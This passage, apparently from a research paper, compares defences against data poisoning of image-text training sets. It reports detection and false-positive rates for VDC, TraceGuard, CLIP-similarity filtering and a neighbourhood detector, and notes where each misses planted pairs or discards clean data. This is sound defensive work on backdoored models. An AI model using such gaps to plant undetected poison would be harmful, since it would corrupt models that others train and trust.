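| VDC, which asks questions about the image | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| Huang and colleagues' detector | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| TraceGuard | 98.4% | 5.4% |

Filtering by CLIP similarity removed more than 93% of the planted pairs in six set-ups but less than 27% in the other thirteen, so the average is not typical of either group. A high similarity score therefore doesn't prove that a pair is harmless.

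The neighbourhood detector removed only 4.8% of the planted pairs, even when the attack used a simple visible patch. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier results, including its AUROC of 99.9% on that kind of attack in the original paper. The detector depends heavily on the model that supplies the embeddings, which may explain some of the gap. Planting harmless test pairs in a copy of the data would show whether the detector finds them before anyone relies on it.

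TraceGuard's results come from its own developers, who report that it missed one attack's planted pairs at low poisoning rates. On datasets with no planted pairs, it still discarded 5% to 10% of the data from a single source and 20% of a mixture of sources. Dataset builders rarely know whether anyone has poisoned their data, so they would have to accept this loss even when no one had. Li and colleagues warn that TraceGuard may remove a larger share of some sources than of others, which would change the make-up of the dataset.
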